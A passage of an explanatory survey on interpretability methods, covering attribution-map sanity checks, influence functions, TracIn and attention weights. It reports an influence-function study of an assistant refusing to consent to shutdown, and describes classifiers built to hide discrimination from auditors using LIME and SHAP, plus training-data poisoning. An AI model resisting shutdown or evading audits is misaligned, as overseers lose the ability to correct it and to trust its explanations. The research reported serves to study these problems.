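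They prove that the first training step of their method reproduces versions of the older formulas. The initial gradient of the ranking scores is a version of gradient times input, and the expected result after one step is a version of integrated gradients. Further training corrects these estimates using the effects of replacing the components.

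## Do attribution maps reflect the model?

An attribution map can highlight the right animal in a photograph for reasons that have little to do with the network. A method that only traces the outlines in the photograph will produce a sensible-looking map for any classifier. From 2017 onwards, researchers devised tests that do not rely on a person judging whether a map looks right. They randomized the network's weights, deleted the highlighted pixels, changed the input slightly, and compared methods with one another.

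### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. Their first test works as follows:

1. Compute a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
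4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, needed 17 such stages. Randomizing a single layer at a time gave similar results.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a collection of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. This network could only guess the labels of new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

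The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, so these methods passed. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed in the first test, no matter how much of the network was random. In the second test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The bird in their maps was still recognizable after several groups of layers had become random. But the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so whether a pixel counted for or against the class was now unrelated to the original map.

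The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input. In the digit images, where the background is 0, even random gradients produce a picture of the digit. Many researchers displayed only the size of the scores, which hides the fact that the signs are random.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no training and has no access to the classifier, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A tiny network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest helps explain the resemblance. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around that pixel are active. In a photo of a bird, an even patch of sky makes them all active or all inactive, so the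 gradient is the same throughout the patch. At the edge of a wing, the set of active neurons changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. A person who sees the bird's outline in the map may easily mistake it for the network's reason for answering "bird".

### Replies to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights it, but a random network may also respond mostly to it. Any similarity between the two maps could therefore come from the picture rather than the method. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection used to train image classifiers, have the same problem because they show one object in the center.

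So they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the picture than a random network would. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, but highlighted both halves for the random network in the photograph task. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test on these tasks.

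Guided backpropagation does depend on the network's weights, since a method that ignored them would fail the test on every task, and it clearly passes on a few. It is still not safe to rely on for ordinary photographs, where its map can look much the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both now pass.

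Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the randomization test. In 1,000 photographs, they blurred the patches that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they do poorly when the network's weights are randomized. Several members of the team had helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

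The first argument is that Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in a way that favors noise. Their measure, a standard one for images, depends on how much two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise do not vary together, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which partly explains why they did well.

The second argument is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and both feed a neuron with random weights. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the strong group raises the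 neuron's total, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of raising it at least as much. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but they advise using the test only to detect whether randomization has any effect, never to rank the methods that pass. They also point out that the signs of a method's scores matter. In a 2018 note, Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps those signs.

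### Removing pixels and retraining

When patches of an image are blurred, the prediction may again fall because the network was not trained on images like the altered one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on anything like them.

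Their test is therefore called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average color, and trained five new networks on the altered images. If the method has found the informative pixels, the new networks should do badly.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters with an artificial dataset of 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed the top-ranked inputs without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all twelve useless inputs were gone.

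The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in percent, when the top 90% of pixels are removed. Lower accuracy means a better ranking. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs sorted by species.

| Ranking of the pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 |
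| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.4 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods did worse than both random choice and the edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, removing the pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65.0%, less than two points below normal.

The two successful methods are variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance across the noisy maps. Squaring a single map brought only a small gain, and Hooker and colleagues could not say why combining squaring with averaging works so well. They noticed that these two methods tend to delete whole objects, while the others delete pixels scattered across the image.

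The retraining matters because neighboring pixels carry much the same information. A map might correctly identify the pixels that the original network relied on, but once those are deleted, a new network could learn the same thing from the pixels next to them. The positions of the deleted pixels might also trace the object's outline, which the new network could learn to use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain, and that redundant inputs can make a good ranking look poor.

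*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the remove-and-retrain test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs. Grad-CAM did well. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper suggests that the test favors smooth maps. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved that method's result to about Grad-CAM's level. A poor result is thus good evidence that a method fails to locate the information in a dataset, but weaker evidence that it misdescribes a particular network.

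### Small changes and deliberate deception

Even if a map is right for one picture, a nearly identical picture may have a very different map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such pairs. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. They made these changes in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to alter the map as much as possible, and kept only results that left the predicted label unchanged.

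"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" showed that small changes to a photograph of a trailer truck could move the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image correctly. The manipulation worked on maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

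Random changes of the same size also altered the maps. Over 512 photographs, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. The maps looked less different than this figure suggests, because random changes mostly reshuffled the scores locally and preserved the map's overall shape.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient describes how the network responds near one input, and it can be correct for both pictures if the network responds differently to them. The film-review network can also respond differently to similar inputs. With one praising word, raising the number of insults from 0.9 to 1.1 activates neuron B. The output only moves from 0 to −0.3, and the review counts as not favorable in both cases, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 3 for praise and from 0 to −3 for insults. A gradient map may therefore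 be faithful for a single input and still be a poor basis for general claims about the network.

The model's owner can also deceive the user. LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial inputs, which are often easy to tell apart from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building classifiers that make discriminatory predictions on real records but switch to a harmless rule when a record looks artificial. An auditor who uses either method then gets an explanation of the harmless rule.

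One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and an underlying classifier that decided who was high-risk from race alone. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84%. The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the underlying classifier on all the test records, and the version built to fool SHAP did so on 91%. When Slack and colleagues made these versions worse at detecting artificial records, race reappeared in the explanations. Explanations that use more realistic inputs should therefore be harder to fool in this way. The experiments did not cover gradient methods.

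### When methods disagree

People who use attribution in their work often run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Almost all of them thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. One recalled a loan application that the model had denied. One method scored a past bankruptcy as contributing to the denial, and another scored it as favoring approval.

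Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Feature agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement also requires a feature to have the same position in both lists. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest, and another ranks income, region and debt, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Researchers used six such measures to compare six methods on four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed on tables, text and images. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the answers, people either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do.

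Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the "not good" example above, leave-one-out and the Shapley value gave "good" opposite signs, and both were correct because they measure different things. Agreement is also only weak evidence that two methods are right, because they can share a fault. Chaszczewicz reports a related objection by Neely and colleagues that testing one method by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly ideal.

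This also limits a remedy proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more often. Users see fewer contradictory explanations, but they still need separate evidence that the explanation the methods agree on is faithful to the model.

### Impossibility theorems

Better attribution methods cannot remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. These tasks include predicting how a model responds to small changes in an input, identifying features the model should not use, and advising people on how to get a different decision.

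The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It also assumes that the method is linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both assumptions. Finally, the model must belong to a reasonably flexible family, which neural networks easily do.

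Two models with a single input x show how scores can fail. In both, the baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly would raise the first output and lower the second, so the score doesn't help predict the direction of the change.

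Because integrated gradients is linear, the problem also occurs in models with many inputs. One can add to a model a function of a single input that is zero at the baseline and at the input's actual value, but steep at the actual value. Integrated gradients gives this function a score of 0, so none of the model's scores change, although the model now responds quite differently to small changes in that input.

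The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not how often they do so on networks that people actually train. It also does not cover methods that lack either property, such as the plain gradient, which is not complete and by definition describes the response to very small changes. People can still test a model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because running the model many times on suitable inputs can then work better than elaborate attribution methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they erased the source tag from a horse photograph.

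*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if income and home value carry almost the same information about loan applicants, one model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on home value. Rankings that are faithful to each model will differ, so a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features unordered.

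### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

With language models, researchers can build test cases in which they know at least part of what a correct attribution should show. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models short passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it has relied on memory. When two passages name different cities, the answer shows which one the model used.

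They tested four methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including the largest GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The first, feature ablation, replaces one token at a time with a meaningless filler. The second is integrated gradients, and the third displays the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The fourth, which they call MechLight, searches all layers for the head that most favors the given answer over its rival and displays that head's attention weights.

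One of their measures is how much the five highest scores in the passage reveal about where the answer came from. With a single contradicting passage, feature ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight about 17%. Integrated gradients and last-layer attention removed only about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed the most, 25%, compared with 18% for feature ablation.

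All four methods became less accurate as passages got longer. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients were also biased toward the later passage, and the two attention methods toward the earlier one. Integrated gradients and last-layer attention had scored well on the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove or keep the highest-scoring words, so a good score on those tests does not guarantee that a method can identify the source of an answer.

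Integrated gradients might have done better in this comparison with a finer calculation, since Sun and colleagues approximated it with only 10 points along the path, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues had needed. MechLight chooses its attention head after the model has answered, and it chooses differently for answers from the passage and answers from memory, which may make the two cases easier to tell apart. Chaszczewicz warns that success on cases with known answers may not carry over to ordinary data.

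Some researchers now want to change how models are trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual methods explain models that were never trained to be explained. The team, at the company Guide Labs, includes Julius Adebayo, who led the work on randomization tests. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore hidden words, so researchers can hide a word to measure its contribution without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

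The company reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This kind of training addresses the problem of unnatural inputs, which affects LIME, SHAP and every test that deletes words. It does not resolve how to divide credit among words that act together, as in "not good".

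## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

An attribution map relates a prediction to parts of the input. The prediction also depends on the training examples, which shaped the model's weights. Researchers usually define an example's influence as how the prediction would change if that example had been missing from the training data. They can measure this directly by retraining without the example, but doing so for each of a million examples would take a million training runs.

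*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated how removing a training example would change a model's prediction, without retraining the model. It used influence functions, which statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller problems, such as one with 24 examples and 10 parameters.

### The influence-function estimate

The loss measures how wrong a model is on an example, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that lowest point the gradient of the average loss is zero, because the pulls of the individual examples cancel out. Without example z, its pull is missing, and the lowest point moves. If the average loss curves steeply, it moves only a little. If the loss is nearly flat, it can move a long way. The estimate therefore divides the missing pull by the curvature:

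θ without z ≈ θ + (1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here θ stands for the parameters, n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, replaces dividing by a single number.

Koh and Liang then worked out what this does to the loss on a test example:

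influence(z, test) = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the rate at which the test loss changes as z gets more weight in training, so a negative influence means z helps. Removing z changes the test loss by about −influence/n.

A model with one parameter shows how good the estimate is. Suppose it predicts a film's rating as θ times the number of praising words in a review. Three of its four training reviews have 1, 1 and 2 praising words, and their ratings equal those counts. The fourth has 2 praising words but a rating of 7. With half the squared error as the loss, training gives θ = 2.

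The curvature is the average squared word count, (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5. For the odd review the model predicts 4, so the gradient is 2 × (4 − 7) = −6. Removing the review should change θ by (1/4) × (−6)/2.5 = −0.6, to 1.4. Retraining on the other three reviews gives θ = 1. For a new review with three praising words, retraining lowers the prediction from 6 to 3, while the estimated θ gives 4.2.

The estimate gets the direction right but is too small in magnitude, because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and the odd review supplied 40% of that. In a larger dataset, one example supplies less of the curvature, so the estimate is more accurate. With ten copies of each review, removing one of the odd ones changes θ by −0.0625, and the estimate is −0.06.

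### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, that makes about 12 quadrillion entries, and the computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient without constructing the matrix. They do this in many small steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, and can then reuse the result for every training example.

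Leaving out the Hessian would take less computation but give misleading results. Koh and Liang tried this with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s hurt the model's ability to recognize a test image of a 7, because the model treated them as very different from that image. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training set appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt.

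They also compared the full estimates with the results of retraining. The two matched closely for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, their correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

### Finding the examples behind a mistake

Koh and Liang showed how the scores could expose a fault in a dataset. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of about 20,000 patients. Of the 24 children under ten, three had returned. To create a fault, Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the others, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked children. But for a misclassified child, the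 four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential example.

Koh and Liang also used influence to find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 10% of the 4,147 emails in a spam dataset and ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. A mislabeled example tends to rank high because little else in the data supports its label. Checking emails in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking them at random or starting with the highest losses.

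An attacker can use the same calculation. Koh and Liang took an image classifier that correctly labeled 591 of 600 photographs of dogs and fish, and retrained its top layer on slightly altered data. For 57% of the 591 photographs, an invisible change to a single training image was enough to flip the prediction. Altering ten training images was enough for all but one of the photographs.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied influence functions to text, as an alternative to highlighting words. The paper reverses the sign of the score, so a positive score means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the training example.

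### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which examines the actual training run instead of estimating what would change if an example were missing. Suppose a network trains on one example at a time. TracIn credits each step's change in the loss on a test example to the training example used in that step. The credits add up to the total fall in the test loss. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, compares TracIn to integrated gradients, whose scores also add up to a total change. Mukund Sundararajan co-invented both methods.

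Tracking every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers routinely save during training:

TracIn(z, test) = Σ over checkpoints of η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(test)

η is the step size, and both gradients come from the saved parameters. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the test loss, and the score is positive. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints.

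In the film-rating example, suppose the test review has three praising words and a true rating of 3, the step size is 0.01, and the checkpoints are at θ = 0 and θ = 2. At θ = 0, the gradients are −14 for the odd review and −9 for the test review, so the first checkpoint contributes 0.01 × (−14) × (−9) = 1.26. At θ = 2, the gradients are −6 and 9, so the second contributes −0.54. The odd review helped at first by pushing θ up from 0, but later it kept θ too high. The total TracIn score is 0.72, which marks the review as helpful, although retraining without it makes the test prediction exactly right. The score also depends on the choice of checkpoints, since two more at θ = 2 would make it negative. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

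TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss. It also handles duplicates better, because it assigns influence to both copies of an example. Removing only one copy may change nothing, even though the pair matters a great deal.

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues took the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 and changed 10% of the labels to the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. They then ranked the photographs by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same photograph. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled photographs, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and another method. To save computation, all three methods used only the network's last layer.

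These results show that the rankings help clean data, but a method can find wrong labels without correctly estimating how each example affects each prediction. Unusual examples can also dominate the scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier finding that some outliers have very large gradients, which exaggerates their influence. Pruthi and colleagues filtered out misclassified training examples before looking for patterns in text and photographs.

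### Poor agreement with retraining

The derivation of influence functions assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a model that has reached it. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed examples and continued training from the existing parameters to test whether the estimates still worked.

The table shows how well the estimated ranking of 40 highly influential training examples agreed with the ranking from retraining, where 1 means perfect agreement. Each figure is for the test image with the highest loss. The networks are ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

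| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The small network resembles the one for which Koh and Liang reported good results. Even for this network, agreement dropped for training examples with less extreme scores. Agreement also depended on training details. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and 0.51 without it.

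On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was an unreliable standard here. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that they could manipulate influence scores, as they had attribution maps, by making tiny changes to an image. The scores depend on the gradient for the test image, and a small change to the image can alter that gradient considerably.

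### An answer to a different question

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argued that the estimates were mostly sound but people had compared them with the wrong thing. It divided the difference between the estimates and the results of retraining into five parts. Two are true errors, which arise because the estimate treats a curved relationship as a straight line and solves for H⁻¹ only approximately.

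The other three arise because the estimate and retraining measure different things. Retraining from scratch can end at quite different parameters, while the estimate stays near the existing ones. Researchers also add a small number λ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse, which keeps the estimate even closer to the existing parameters. Developers often stop training early, so retraining mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of training for longer. In most of the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these differences were at least ten times as large as the true errors.

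They concluded that influence functions approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function. It finds the parameters that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(new output, old output) − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_old‖²

The sum runs over the training examples. D measures how far the model's output has moved, and for the loss in the film-rating example it is half the squared difference. The middle term favors a higher loss on z, and the last keeps the parameters close to their old values. Together, the terms push the model to unlearn z while changing as little else as possible.

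Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of digit classifiers. For a small fully connected network, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.22 with the results of retraining from the existing parameters, and 0.98 with the new function. For a 20-layer ResNet, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81, respectively.

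The new function works well for finding mislabeled examples, which doesn't require retraining. It is less useful for determining whether a model would have learned a fact without a certain document, because a model trained from scratch could have learned it from other documents. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

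### Influence functions for large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million. They approximated the curvature separately for each layer, using two much smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients coming back. Computing a gradient for every text in the full dataset would still have taken as much computation as training the model, so they searched only part of the data, usually at least 10 million passages, and reused each gradient for many queries.

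One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared only phrases with the assistant's answer, such as "continue existing", while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared the answer's theme. The top passage for the larger model came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such answers come mainly from imitating similar behavior in the training data, rather than from sophisticated planning.

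Influence was also spread across many passages. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries with plotted scores, no passage would have multiplied the probability of the answer by more than about 2.7. The answers therefore did not seem to come from memorizing a handful of texts. Word order had a surprisingly large effect. A passage had almost no influence if the words related to the answer came before those related to the prompt.

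Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function because retraining would have taken far too much compute. They warn that the method probably misses large reorganizations of a network during training. They also studied models before the additional training that turns them into assistants, so the results show where an answer could have come from but can't explain why a finished assistant chose it.

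### Training-data attribution in 2025 and 2026

Finding the training data behind an output is still an open problem, according to Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train a model slightly toward its own output, and separately away from it, then measure which training texts the model predicts better or worse as a result.

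Other methods retrain models but use the same training runs to estimate the effects of many examples. Barez and colleagues describe datamodels, a 2022 technique that trains many models on random subsets of the data. It then fits a linear model that predicts an output from which examples were present, much as LIME does with the parts of an input. TRAK, from 2023, gets results of similar quality from only a few trained models by working with compressed gradients. Two training runs on the same data can differ, so a 2025 method estimates how an example affects the range of outputs across runs.

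OLMoTrace (2025) instead searches trillions of words of training text for passages that match a model's output exactly. It is good at finding text the model may have memorized, but a match doesn't show that the passage influenced the output. It can also miss important sources that share no phrases with the output, as may happen when the model translates or reasons.

Influence functions have become more practical. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for large language models, computes attributions on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries. Researchers have also begun to trace a model's internal concepts, as well as its outputs, back to training data. Barez and colleagues still list accumulating approximation errors, differences between training runs, and the computation required for the largest models as unsolved problems.

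*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging these methods by how well they help developers choose training data, compared with other methods that use the same amount of compute. This test would be practical where retraining the model without each example is impossible. The paper cautions that the examples with the most influence so far may not be the best ones to train on next.

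## Attention weights: what they show and whether they explain predictions

A model with attention produces numbers that look like importance scores while making its prediction, whereas attribution and influence scores take extra computation afterward. Each time the model updates a word's vector, it gives every word in the text a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers displayed these weights as heatmaps and often took the words with the largest weights to be the reason for the model's answer. In 2019, several teams tested whether this interpretation was correct.

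### How an attention head computes its weights

An attention head multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update word i, the head compares the query of word i with the key of every word j and then averages the values:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ over m of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σ over j of αᵢⱼ × vⱼ

αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from word i to word j, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The first formula is called a softmax. The exponentials make all the scores positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1.

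Suppose an attention head updates "cats" in "dogs chase cats". Its queries and keys have four entries each, and the dot products of the query for "cats" with the three words' keys are 2, 4 and 0, in order. Dividing these by √4 gives 1, 2 and 0, whose exponentials are about 2.72, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives weights of 0.24 for "dogs", 0.67 for "chase" and 0.09 for "cats" itself.

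The model computes these weights as part of making a prediction, so they don't have to be estimated afterwards, and there is one for each input word. They also looked sensible in an early translation model, whose weights Bahdanau and colleagues displayed in 2015 (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). As the model wrote each word, the largest weight often fell on the source word it was translating.

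### What BERT's heads attend to

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT, 12 in each of 12 layers, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous word, and five put more than half on the next. Others, mainly in the lower layers, spread their weight over the whole passage.

To look for grammar in the attention heads, they used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with the grammatical relations marked. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of the related word. Because related words are often a similar distance apart, they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation, in percent.

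| Relation | Example | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | "the" to "dog" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | "cats" to "chase" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | "was" to "seen" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition to its object | "in" to "park" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "film" to "review" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject to its verb | "dogs" to "chase" | 58.5 | 45.5 |

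BERT learned these patterns without grammatical labels. Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the results slightly, but chance cannot explain them. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) picked the larger BERT's best heads in the same way. The best head reached 86% for direct objects, but only 13% in a copy of the network with random weights.

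Neither team found a head that captures the grammar of a whole sentence. A parse tree links every word except the root to the word it depends on. Clark and colleagues' best single head got 34.5% of these links right, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues supplied the correct root and turned each head's weights into the highest-scoring complete tree, but the results were not much better than a chain linking each word to its neighbor. The grammatical information is spread across heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads together with standard word vectors, it got 77% of the links right, compared with 58% for a classifier that used only the word vectors and the distances between words.

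BERT's largest attention weights often fell on separators, meaningless tokens that its input format places after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, separators received more than half of all attention, whereas an even spread would give two separators among 128 tokens about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 onwards, slightly changing the weight on the separator had almost no effect on BERT's predictions.

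Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed how a large weight can have so little effect. A head adds up weights multiplied by vectors, so a word's contribution depends on both:

contribution of word j to word i = ‖αᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ)‖

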